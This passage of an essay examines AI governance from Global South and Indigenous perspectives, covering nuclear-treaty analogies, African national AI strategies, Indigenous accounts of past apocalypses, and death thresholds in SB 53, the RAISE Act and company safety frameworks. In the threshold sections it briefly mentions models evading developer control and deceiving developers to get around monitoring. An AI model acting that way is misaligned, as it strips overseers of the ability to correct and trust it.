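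More than half a century after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the five states it recognises as nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. India never joined the treaty and has long called it discriminatory. A similar agreement on AI could let those leading in AI keep their most powerful systems because they built them first, while everyone else promised not to build any.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One proposal, "Chips for Peace", would have member states regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to non-members. Hatz notes that such a "club" risks deepening the division between states, a criticism people also make of the nuclear regime.

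The review also describes the Baruch Plan, which failed for this reason. The United States proposed it in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On one account in the review, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could threaten each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. Countries without the bomb also benefit when their neighbours don't build one, and nearly every country has joined the treaty, even though this account makes it look like a deal for the convenience of the strong.

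The comparison fails in several ways, some of which make the objection stronger:

- **AI has far more uses.** A country can have good hospitals and a growing economy without nuclear weapons. A country without advanced AI might fall behind in medicine, farming and education, so it would give up much more.
- **Peaceful and dangerous uses are harder to separate.** Inspectors can check whether a country is diverting reactor fuel. A model that finds software flaws for a bank can find them for a thief, so the leaders would have an excuse to withhold the benefits they had promised to share.
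- **Software spreads more easily than uranium.** People can copy a trained model, and methods improve quickly. A division between AI haves and have-nots would therefore be harder to enforce and might not last as long.
- **Countries do not agree about the danger.** Everyone knew what had happened at Hiroshima. A treaty to prevent an AI catastrophe would ask some governments to accept a certain loss to prevent a danger in which they may not believe.

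The nuclear regime also has problems that an AI treaty could inherit. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that nuclear-weapon states can protect themselves and their allies from sanctions, and that North Korea simply left the NPT in 2003.

Supporters of controls have tried to improve on the bargain. One proposal in Hatz's review, "NPT+", would allow limited proliferation of advanced AI, with rules on its use and a system for sharing the benefits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* also tries to balance wide access with non-proliferation. But a country can receive AI services without having any influence over the terms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that controls built into chips could give the Global South a system it "can use but cannot govern", unless poorer countries get help to build their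 own computing capacity and institutions.

### Who defines the risks

*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that the vast majority of states are not directly involved in international discussions of AI governance. Fairness is one reason to include them, but the article suggests the strongest argument is perhaps practical. Rules have to be global to be effective, because dangerous projects can otherwise move to countries the rules don't cover.

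Representation varies a good deal between bodies. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a new scientific panel on AI. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists eight from African countries, or 20%, close to Africa's share of the world's population. The United States and China have two each. The panel will assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but it cannot make rules.

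Technical work on safety is less representative. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) report in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They also cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, which have many languages and less dependable infrastructure. A model could pass such a test and still be unsafe for users there.

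The international summits have changed more visibly. Safety dominated the first, at Bletchley in 2023, and in 2026 New Delhi became the first host in the Global South. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Indian organisers asked who controls the resources AI depends on and how to get AI to the people who are hardest to reach, questions the earlier safety-focused summits had not prioritised. But a host can change the agenda more easily than it can get powerful countries to make commitments, and Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* reports that many of India's priorities ended up in working groups and voluntary initiatives.

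India's conduct also drew criticism from people who wanted it to speak for the Global South. 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* accuses the government of settling for a place among the powerful and courting investment from technology companies it had criticised. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American pact on AI and chip supply chains. CircleID's *AI the Squandered Opportunity in India* presents this as a realignment with worrying consequences for Brazil and the rest of the Global South.

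The vote on the UN panel showed similar divisions. The Assembly approved the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries, asked that these countries be fairly included in AI governance and regretted that there had been a vote at all. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia abstained.

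### What African governments emphasise

If more African governments took part, they might not put extinction first. In July 2026 Iluobe and Selvan examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten African states and the African Union. They also read the African Union's AI strategy and national AI strategies. They count twelve countries with strategies in their introduction but list thirteen in their table.

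They distinguish "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as the concentration of AI power, the weakening of democracy and advanced AI that pursues goals harmful to people. They then read each strategy in full and rated its emphasis on development and safety. Every strategy rated high on development, but the safety ratings varied widely.

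| Emphasis on safety | National strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

Most of the safety concerns were about immediate risks, and there was little sustained discussion of structural ones. The African Union's strategy rated medium to high on safety but also contained little about structural risks.

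These governments may have different priorities. Iluobe and Selvan quote the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa should not even talk about AI while people lack electricity. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". A government could take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously and still decide that its own money would do more good in clinics and power stations. A survival-first standard would then replace priorities the government had thought through with someone else's.

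Or officials may lack the staff and information to assess distant risks. Disinformation and data breaches have identifiable victims and fit into existing law, while power concentration is harder to write policy for and no country can deal with it alone. Iluobe and Selvan see some merit in both explanations, but they reject the idea that safety is a luxury that can wait, because AI is already causing harm in Africa and decisions about infrastructure will be hard to reverse. They also cite evidence that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. Magaard, writing about audits, thinks a lack of capacity is mostly a lack of funding, since people acquire expertise when someone pays for it.

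The study cannot settle the matter, because public documents do not show what officials considered and rejected. It also does not compare African countries with rich ones. If well-staffed governments elsewhere also wrote mainly about growth and near-term harms, limited capacity would be a poor explanation for the African pattern. Egypt and South Africa have two of the continent's largest economies, yet their strategies rated low and medium on safety, which suggests that resources do not fully explain the pattern.

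The ratings are also rough and depend partly on which document is rated. Ethiopia's strategy scored medium to high on safety, while its speeches scored low. The structural risks that governments mostly leave out include the concentration of AI power, which critics of existential-risk framing say deserves more attention. This omission is therefore a problem for those critics as well as for people worried about extinction. One exception is Kenya's strategy, which discusses the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data by outsiders.

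A minister's speech may also be meant for investors, and it is weak evidence of what the population thinks. Most African states have no national AI strategy. Civil-society groups sometimes want different things from their governments. In the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two coalitions asked the UN for AI development that is led by the Global South, protects human rights and respects ecological limits. A government trying to attract data centres may not welcome the ecological condition. Some researchers in the Global South want their governments to do more to prevent catastrophe. Opinion polls are better evidence than official speeches of how many of their fellow citizens agree.

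## Indigenous arguments that the apocalypse has already happened

Governments in the Global South can send delegates to a summit on AI, but the US and Canadian governments speak for Indigenous peoples in North America. Some Indigenous scholars object more fundamentally to warnings about the end of the world because, they argue, their own worlds have already ended. They usually make this point about climate change, but it also bears on any argument that puts humanity's survival first.

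### Living in an ancestor's dystopia

The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, lists what many non-Indigenous people dread most about climate change: collapsing ecosystems, lost species, economic crashes, forced relocation and the disintegration of cultures. Indigenous peoples have already been through all of these because of colonialism. Whyte draws on a remark by the organiser Lee Sprague that Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have understood as a dystopian future.

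Whyte's main example is the Anishinaabe peoples of the Great Lakes, who include the Potawatomi, Ojibwe and Odawa. Political authority traditionally shifted with the seasons among their clans, lodges and villages. American settlers claimed title to the land, tried to end the seasonal system and dismissed the leadership of women. In the nineteenth century, some Potawatomi were relocated to Kansas and Oklahoma. Whyte cites Robin Kimmerer's point that this was already a forced change of climate, and that it cut people off from the plants and animals they knew. Anishinaabe people today have worse health and less wealth than their neighbours, and most Americans have never heard of them. Whyte thinks the ancestors of today's Anishinaabe would have been horrified that so much could change so quickly.

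Lawrence Gross, an Anishinaabe scholar enrolled on the White Earth Reservation in Minnesota, writes that the Anishinaabeg saw their world end early in the twentieth century, and calls the aftermath "postapocalypse stress syndrome". Garcia (2015), writing about Gross's book *Anishinaabe Ways of Knowing and Being*, says the syndrome combines personal dysfunction, the collapse of institutions and a crisis in people's view of the world. Someone who survives a car crash can usually rely on a family, a hospital and perhaps a religion, but survivors of an apocalypse may have lost those too. Gross also describes how the Anishinaabeg are building a new world that draws on their traditions and modern life.

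Whyte quotes a figure from the scholars Heather Davis and Zoe Todd of 50 million Indigenous people lost in the Americas. King (2026), in *AI is Anti-Indigenous*, cites an estimate that 95% of the people in the Americas died in the first 130 years after contact with Europeans. Together, the figures would imply a population of about 53 million before contact. Both are rough because nobody counted at the time, and 95% is towards the high end of what scholars have proposed. A people of a few thousand could disappear entirely without the deaths reaching any global threshold for a catastrophe.

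Mussi (2022), in *North American Indigenous Perceptions of the Apocalypse*, describes Canada's residential schools as apocalyptic in their effects. The schools operated for more than a century, and the last federal one, in Saskatchewan, closed in 1996. Staff gave Indigenous children numbers and new names, cut their hair and punished them for speaking their own languages. Many children suffered physical or sexual abuse, and neglect led to disease and death. Mussi especially emphasizes the attack on kinship. The schools separated children from their families, their homelands and the languages in which they would have learned about both.

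### How a world can end while its people live

A "world" in this sense is roughly the relationships, institutions and ideas through which a people makes sense of life. *On Wor(l)ds and Pandemics* gives the example of the Taíno, the first Indigenous society to face the European invasion of the Americas. Smallpox and other diseases, along with weapons and the Bible, destroyed the Taíno world, while the human species survived.

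The philosopher Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope* (2006) explains how a way of life can end even though its people survive. An essay in The Point retells Lear's account of Plenty Coups, the last chief of the Crow nation. The US government confined him and his people to a reservation in 1884. Late in life Plenty Coups told his story to a white writer but would not talk about the years after the buffalo disappeared. "After this nothing happened," he said. Yet in those years he married, moved to the reservation and testified before Congress several times.

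Lear bases his explanation on a practice called counting coups. A Crow warrior won honour through feats such as striking an enemy fighter with a stick or stealing a horse tied up in an enemy camp. On the reservation, where the authorities had outlawed tribal warfare, taking a neighbouring tribe's horse was simply theft. However brave the thief, the act could no longer count as a coup, because the way of life that gave it meaning had gone. The Crow had lost many of the concepts they used to tell a good life from a bad one, as well as the opportunity to do something they valued. Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, said of raising her children on the reservation, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand."

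The Crow's experience is a problem for the argument that everyone can agree to put survival first because every way of life needs living people. The Crow survived but could not carry on their way of life. They also lost control of their future, but they lost it to other humans, so humanity as a whole kept as much control as before. A future could therefore meet the survival-first standard even if hundreds of peoples lost their ways of life.

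The wider definition of existential risk does little to account for the losses of a single people, because it concerns the potential of humanity or of intelligent life as a whole. Those losses count only if they drastically reduce that potential.

The end of a way of life is not always a wrong. Few people regret the end of slave-owning societies, and the Crow's neighbours may have welcomed the end of Crow horse raids. The Crow case is an injustice because outsiders forced the change on them. The Point observes that outsiders can still regard the change as a loss that comes with progress, and that supporters of AI often answer objections by alluding to similar trade-offs in the past.

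### Whose world, and who ended it

In *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They criticise popular writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological collapse that offers strategies for protecting the future of "humanity". They argue that its assumptions show a concern with securing "white futures" rather than the future in general. They look to Black, Indigenous and other non-white writers for fairer visions of what could come next.

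Treating the end of the world as a single future event pushes earlier ends, and the question of who caused them, into the background. Whyte cites a study by Mabel Gergan, Sara Smith and Pavithra Vasudevan, who found that many popular images of apocalypse blame "a universal human frailty" and excuse particular systems, such as colonialism. Mussi reports a similar objection from Todd, who is Métis, to the word "Anthropocene", a name for the geological age in which humans change the planet. Todd objects that the word blurs the difference between the nations that run the fossil-fuel economy and those that don't. Davis and Todd go further and describe current climate anxiety as the shock of colonialism finally reaching the countries that started it.

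The charge about white futures is hard to prove as a claim about motive. Some people who write about "humanity" may be thinking mainly of people like themselves, but others may mean everyone, and a whole literature is unlikely to have a single motive. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that writers who have never lost a world may find it natural to place the end of the world in the future, and may then overlook people who would place it in the past. ÓhÉigeartaigh includes the criticism in a scientific review of extinction risks, as a warning that the subject may draw attention from catastrophes that marginalised peoples are already suffering.

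The complaint that warnings of apocalypse hide who is to blame applies to only some warnings about AI. The 2023 statement on extinction refers to the risk "from AI" without mentioning the people who make it. But many people who warn of extinction do name those they hold responsible, even though they rarely mention earlier apocalypses. Jacob Coxon accused two companies of gambling with people's lives, and campaigners for a ban on superintelligence blame the developers as readily as any critic of colonialism would.

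### What urgency has excused

Whyte (2020), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*, argues that people who commit colonial wrongs often defend them as necessary responses to a crisis. The crisis may be real, but Whyte is concerned with how people understand it. In a "crisis epistemology", people experience the present as new and therefore make two presumptions.

One assumption is that the crisis is unprecedented, so the past has few lessons to offer. The United States has been relocating Indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century, to distant territories, shrinking reservations and large cities. Yet American media and officials have described the relocation of Indigenous communities from eroding coasts as the first of its kind. People who forget this history also forget who ended up with the land and what Indigenous communities learned from resisting.

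The other presumption is that the crisis is urgent, so harm to some people is unfortunate but acceptable. During the Cold War, American politicians justified dams on grounds of national security. In the 1950s the Dalles dam in Oregon flooded Celilo Falls, a major fishery. A US senator thanked "our Indian friends" for "a great donation", referring to their surrender of the only way of life some of them knew.

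Whyte finds the same pattern in responses to climate change. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus at Mount Elgon to offset emissions from energy companies in the Netherlands. Whyte quotes Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, who report that the authority violently drove residents out after 1993 and that park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. The Benet, the Indigenous people of the area, lost their grazing land and access to the forest.

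The two presumptions reinforce each other. People who presume that an emergency is unprecedented don't ask how earlier ones turned out, and if they also presume there is no time, they feel no need to answer anyone who does ask. People with good intentions can therefore repeat an old injustice. Whyte quotes Jonathan Logan of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, who said in 2020, "We don't have time to argue about social justice." The survival-first standard is worded more politely, but it also requires people with other claims to wait.

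As an alternative, Whyte proposes an "epistemology of coordination", which judges a situation by the state of the relationships among those it affects. These relationships, which Whyte calls kinship, include animals and the land (some Indigenous writers would also include machines). People who already treat each other with care, reciprocity and respect for consent can respond to sudden change together, but without such bonds some will respond in ways that harm others.

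Whyte admits that kinship takes a long time to build and that ecosystems may not recover in the meantime. This admission weakens the argument more in the case of AI, because if a system that could kill everyone is a few years away, a response that takes generations will come too late to save the relationships as well. Whyte's cases also show only that urgency can be used to excuse harm. A fair test would include emergencies in which speed protected Indigenous people, such as a vaccination campaign during an epidemic.

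Still, people who want to build AI faster claim urgency at least as often as people who fear it. The argument that the United States must stay ahead of China resembles the Cold War case for the dams, and it too would have particular communities give up land and water. A slowdown would leave more time to ask for their consent. Whyte's reasoning therefore counts against the race as well as emergency measures. It counts against a slowdown only if governments impose the burdens of one on people they have not consulted.

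### Which of these arguments are about AI

Of the main texts discussed so far, only King's essay and the one in The Point are about AI. Whyte and Mussi write about climate change, although Whyte suggests that the argument may apply to other crises. Gross writes about Anishinaabe society. Of the other texts, Mitchell and Chaudhury's comes closest to discussing AI, since it criticises writing on human extinction and global catastrophic risks in general.

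Indigenous writers who discuss AI mostly describe it as a continuation of colonialism. King, writing for the Sogorea Te' Land Trust, objects to companies that take data without meaningful consent and build data centres on Native land. King also reports that Amazon withdrew a Plains Cree language book after accusations that AI had written it and its author did not exist. In *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples’ Realities*, Nina Sangma, a Garo writer, discusses what AI will mean for people who have been left out of "rooms and histories and memories". In an essay for the Stanford Humanities Center, Hēmi Whaanga asks whether AI is a new coloniser, and cites a prediction that at least half of the world's languages will face death by the end of the century. Whaanga blames globalisation for this danger, so AI would add to a loss already under way.

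These arguments mainly concern present harms and barely address whether AI could escape human control. King denies that AI is intelligent at all, which is hard to reconcile with what current systems can do. Some of King's figures are also unreliable. For example, King claims that a single large data centre uses 500 million gallons of water a day, which over a year would exceed King's own total for all data centres in the United States.

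Applying the older arguments to extinction from AI is therefore largely an extension of them. The claim that a world can end while the species survives extends well because it does not depend on the cause. Claims about guilt are harder to extend because they need evidence about who is doing what.

### Extinction would leave nobody to rebuild

Critics can reply that extinction differs in kind from everything these writers describe. Gross can write about Anishinaabe recovery because Anishinaabe people survived. Plenty Coups worked with the whites strategically, which helped the Crow avoid worse treatment and gave them the chance to create new rituals, some connected to the old ones. Lear calls his attitude "radical hope" because Plenty Coups trusted that his people would one day have a way of life recognisably their own, though he could not imagine what it would be. Extinction would leave nobody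 to have that hope and would end every Indigenous world along with all the others.

The Point makes a related argument about AI that does not depend on anyone dying. It suggests that the comparison with the Crow fails if AI erodes intellect, imagination and practical reasoning, because people need these faculties to form any shared values. A people that has lost one set of concepts can create another only if its members can still think for themselves.

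The reply also applies to some of the more hopeful statements. On the University of Oxford's *After the End* podcast, a health researcher from the Diné (Navajo) and Apache nations describes an ancestral teaching that "we have always been here and we will always be here". The teaching is an admirable refusal to accept defeat, and it encourages people to plan for their descendants. But as a prediction it relies only on disasters that left survivors, since peoples whom colonisation wiped out completely have no one left to interview.

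I find this reply convincing as an account of what extinction is, but it shows much less about what people may do to prevent it. Suppose a project would destroy the homeland of a people of 5,000 and reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it would save 8,000 lives in expectation, more than the number of people who would lose their homeland, even if we ignore future generations. Each of the 5,000 would also be very slightly safer from extinction. They could agree that extinction is worse than the loss of their world and still refuse, because they would lose nearly everything for a benefit that everyone else would get with almost no sacrifice.

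Past apocalypses can also strengthen the case for prevention. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, writes that if an apocalypse has happened once, "there is no reason why it should not happen again". People who have never experienced one may assume that their institutions will survive. The Crow could imagine defeat by the Sioux and had ideas for coping with it, but nothing in their experience prepared them for what the United States did. An AI catastrophe might likewise take a form that nobody has the concepts to understand. Whyte also quotes the Nishnaabeg writer Leanne Simpson, who says that Indigenous peoples have always adapted but that their stories and culture cannot keep up with the present speed of change. This seems to be a reason to slow down.

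Colonisation is a precedent for a more powerful newcomer taking control, which is how many researchers picture a hostile AI. But the invaders were people, so it is at least as good a precedent for companies and states using a technological advantage to dominate everyone else. A policy based on this history should guard against both dangers.

### Who gets to warn, and who gets to hope

In *After the end of the world?*, Chipato and Chandler (2023) distrust the hope that many scholars find in Indigenous and Black visions of the future. If the apocalypse has already happened, its survivors may look like experts in living among ruins, and others may turn to them for rescue. Chipato and Chandler cite Delf Rothe's criticism that white people then value such knowledge only for their own survival. They also think that celebrating survival makes the present look permanent, as if people could only adapt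 to a violent world. They propose the "Black Horizon" instead, a refusal to imagine a better future until people have dismantled the racist foundations of the present world.

The warning is useful for anyone tempted to add a paragraph of Indigenous wisdom to an AI strategy. But the Black Horizon gives no guidance on how to avoid a catastrophe in the meantime. It is also a poor answer to Gross, whose people are rebuilding for their own sake and can hardly put off teaching their children until modernity ends.

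Davidson, by contrast, defends some talk of apocalypse, depending on who engages in it. Oppressed people invoke an apocalypse "from below". It explains their situation, because ordinary politics offers them very little, and it lets them imagine a way out. Davidson quotes the Indigenous political theorist Nick Estes, who calls Indigenous people "post-apocalyptic". People who already have the power to change things invoke an apocalypse "from above", which hides that power by making their choices look like necessities. One of Davidson's examples is the Silicon Valley billionaires who fear disasters such as misaligned AI and conclude that the only option is to escape to bunkers or space colonies.

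The heads of AI companies fit this description when they say that AI might kill everyone but that they have to keep building it because someone else would. Davidson's test shows that continuing to build is a choice. The test is less helpful for judging the warning about extinction, because a powerful person's warning can be true. It is also hard to apply to people who are neither oppressed nor in charge of anything, such as an academic who fears extinction or a voter who wants a pause.

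Davidson considers the strongest case against the view that every apocalypse is the end of a particular group's world, which is the philosopher Günther Anders's claim that nuclear war would wipe out the human species. Davidson replies that even this claim comes from a particular position and refers to the end of a particular world. Every claim comes from a particular position, but the second part of the reply seems wrong if Anders meant literal extinction, because a war that killed every human being would end every group's world.

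## Death thresholds and the disasters they leave out

Many scholarly definitions of a global catastrophe require so many deaths that a whole nation could die without meeting them. Lawmakers and AI companies often set far lower thresholds for harm. The complaint that existential-risk framing overlooks small peoples and poor countries therefore fits some definitions much better than others.

### The figures now in use

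Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), give a range rather than an exact minimum. They consider a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage too small to count, but one that kills ten million people or does $10 trillion of damage large enough, even if some regions escape unharmed. Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, in a 2016 report also called *Global Catastrophic Risks*, require the deaths of about a tenth of the world's population or a comparable impact. Cremer and Kemp say that a tenth is a typical figure and that most definitions would include the Black Death.

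American state laws use much smaller numbers. California's SB 53 requires safety frameworks that address "catastrophic risk". The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one of a developer's most capable models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". An earlier version, summarised by the California State Assembly, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

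New York made a similar change. The original RAISE Act covered harm to 100 or more people, and lawmakers then adopted California's figure of more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers harm to thousands of people. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with the law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*, so the higher figure may change.

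Anthropic sets no number. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leaves legal definitions to separate documents.

| Source | Minimum harm | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley | Five billion deaths | None |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | About a tenth of the world's population | Or a comparable impact |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Somewhere between 10,000 and ten million deaths, or between $10 billion and $10 trillion | Global scale |
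| Anthropic's scaling policy | No figure. Examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | None in the definition |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | New, measurable, and either sudden or beyond remedy |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Single incident with a listed cause |
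| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, and a fall in share values does not count as damage |
| OpenAI's Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage | Single incident |

Anthropic does judge new chemical and biological weapons by whether they could do as much harm as COVID-19. That pandemic also shows how hard it can be to apply a death threshold. Governments have reported about seven million COVID-19 deaths, which is below a threshold of ten million, but the World Health Organization estimates that there were nearly 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. Much of the gap comes from countries where many deaths go unregistered, so a threshold based on official counts would work worst where records are poorest.

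### Whole nations below the threshold

A tenth of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people is 830 million. Nigeria has about 240 million people, or 2.9% of the world's population. If all of them died, the toll would be roughly three times that of the Second World War but less than a third of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues require.

Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, has about 10,000 people. If all of them died, the toll would be about a thousandth of ten million. Bostrom and Ćirković give almost exactly that toll as an example of a disaster too small to count as a global catastrophe.

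| If everyone died in | Approximate deaths | Over 50? | Thousands? | Ten million? | A tenth of humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 10,000 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nigeria | 240 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United States | 350 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| India | 1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The one-tenth threshold does not favour rich countries. The United States and the European Union together have about 800 million people, so even the deaths of everyone in both would fall slightly short of it. Only India and China have enough people to reach it alone. The threshold counts each death equally and gives no extra weight to the loss of a whole nation. This matters most to small nations, and about half of the world's states have fewer than ten million people.

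A disaster that killed every Nigerian would also do enormous damage elsewhere, so it could count as having "comparable impact". But it would then qualify partly because of what it did to everyone else. The loss of Tuvalu would not qualify this way, because it would barely affect the world economy.

A defender can reply that "global" simply describes a disaster's size, and that calling the destruction of Tuvalu a national catastrophe does not make it less terrible. This is a good reply if the word is only a label, but there is a problem when people use the label to decide what deserves money. Cremer and Kemp report that Bostrom used "existential risk" this way, arguing that spending limited resources on lesser catastrophes would waste them. Some of that spending would presumably go to what he called "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

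### A billion dollars in Malawi

A $1 billion loss is about 0.003% of annual output in the United States, which is about $31 trillion. Americans produce that much in 17 minutes. Malawi's annual output is roughly $12 billion, so the same loss there would be about 8% of it, or a month's work.

A poor country has less property to destroy, so a disaster there has to be worse to cause a fixed dollar amount of damage. In 2023 Cyclone Freddy killed more than 600 people in Malawi and drove some 650,000 from their homes. The government put the damage and losses at about half a billion dollars, half of California's $1 billion threshold. Losing one large data centre could cost more than that threshold even if nobody were hurt.

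The death threshold partly makes up for this. A disaster needs to meet only one of the two figures, and an AI catastrophe as deadly as Freddy would easily meet the one for deaths. Neither state's definition specifies where the victims must live, so 51 deaths in Malawi count as much as 51 in California. But the definitions can still leave out disasters that ruin people without killing them. An AI cyberattack that wiped out $500 million of Malawians' savings would do about as much economic damage as the cyclone, but would meet neither figure.

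### Single incidents and listed causes

A disaster that harms enough people can still fall outside the state laws. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
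- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Suppose 400 clinics use the same AI model to decide which patients need urgent care, and its mistakes cause one extra death a year in each clinic. That is 400 deaths a year, eight times the figure in the law. But no single incident kills more than 50 people, and poor medical advice is not on the list.

The power failure imagined earlier, in which a faulty software update kills 10,000 people in a poorer country, is a single incident and far above the death threshold. It still falls outside the definition because a faulty update is not a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control. If an unsupervised AI model caused the same power failure through a cyberattack, the definition would apply, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

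Both laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government". This would leave out lawful American military use of AI, although autonomous weapons are one of Singh and Vale's main concerns. The exclusion has an ordinary legal reason, since a state has little power to regulate the federal government.

Developers have to report some much smaller events. If they lose control of one of their most capable models and it injures even one person, they must report a "critical safety incident". California gives them 15 days from discovering it, while New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours. In some circumstances, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. Lawmakers therefore set the threshold well below 50 deaths for loss of control, but deaths from bad medical advice would still go unreported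 under these rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses different criteria. The company closely tracks a danger only if someone can describe how AI would cause severe harm and there is a way to test for it. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", so slow harm can qualify only if there is no feasible way to put it right.

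Whether damage can feasibly be remedied depends on who has to pay. A rich country might restore a contaminated water supply within a year, while a poor one might never be able to afford it. OpenAI does not explain whose resources it means. If "feasible" means technically possible, damage that is permanent for the people living with it could count as remediable.

OpenAI's newer Governance Framework, which is meant to satisfy European rules as well as California's, goes further on gradual harm. It covers "harmful manipulation", such as campaigns to interfere with elections or undermine democracy. However, OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and has not set capability levels for it, though it has for weapons and cyberattacks. It expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

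### Intensive and extensive risk

The UN's disaster-risk office distinguishes between intensive and extensive risk, which is useful for understanding harms like the deaths in the clinics. Intensive risk is the risk of severe, relatively rare disasters, such as a major earthquake in a large city. Extensive risk comes from frequent, less severe, mostly local events, such as flash floods and landslides. A definition that requires many deaths in one incident covers intensive risk but leaves out extensive risk, even when the total number of deaths is large.

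The clinics would lose 400 patients every year. The power failure, killing 10,000 people once in 50 years, would cause an average of 200 deaths a year. The extensive risk from the clinics would be twice as deadly, but only the power failure would be large enough to meet a death threshold for a single incident.

Rare disasters also get more attention. Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, compare modern accounts of catastrophe with the ancient story of a great flood, in which one event nearly destroys the world. They write that people can tell stories about slow damage that arises within society, but that these are "not such good stories". Discrimination, which most company frameworks omit, is usually this kind of harm because it consists of many separate decisions.

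The distinction partly weakens the critics' case. In the UN's records of natural disasters, intensive events account for most of the deaths, while extensive ones cause a large share of the damage to homes, schools and local roads. Someone who wanted to save as many lives as possible could therefore have good reason to start with intensive events. But natural hazards may be a poor guide to AI, because a single model can make the same small mistake in thousands of places at once.

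Small events can also have large consequences. A study of volcanoes in Beard and Hobson's collection found that a fairly weak eruption could do worldwide harm if it happened where important infrastructure is concentrated. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is another example, since it begins with many harms that each look manageable.

### The case for a threshold

OpenAI says its "high bar" is meant to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and says it handles other concerns through its usage rules and research on AI's effects on society.

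A high threshold also makes sense when crossing it has serious consequences. OpenAI promises that if a model reaches the "Critical" level in a tracked category, it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. No company would make that promise for every way a model might hurt someone. But this is a reason to have several thresholds with different consequences, and California's law expressly allows developers to set tiered thresholds.

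Another argument is that a country hit by a local disaster can get help from outside. After Cyclone Freddy, Malawi needed about $680 million to recover, which richer countries could easily have provided. If a disaster cost the whole world the same share of its output, the damage would be about $5 trillion and there would be nobody outside to ask for help. This difference is real, but it depends on help arriving, and in recent years donors have often provided half or less of the money that UN humanitarian appeals asked for.

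Permanence matters too, since extinction, unlike a deadly cyclone, would leave nobody to rebuild. But the death of an entire nation would also be permanent, so this is not a reason to overlook Tuvalu.

It is also hard to know in advance which disasters will be permanent. Cremer and Kemp observe that economists struggle to forecast output even a year ahead, and argue that nobody understands society well enough to separate existential catastrophes neatly from other global ones. They consider the present distinction arbitrary. An arbitrary threshold can still be useful, as speed limits are, but it should not carry much moral weight.

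### Counting the share of a nation or people

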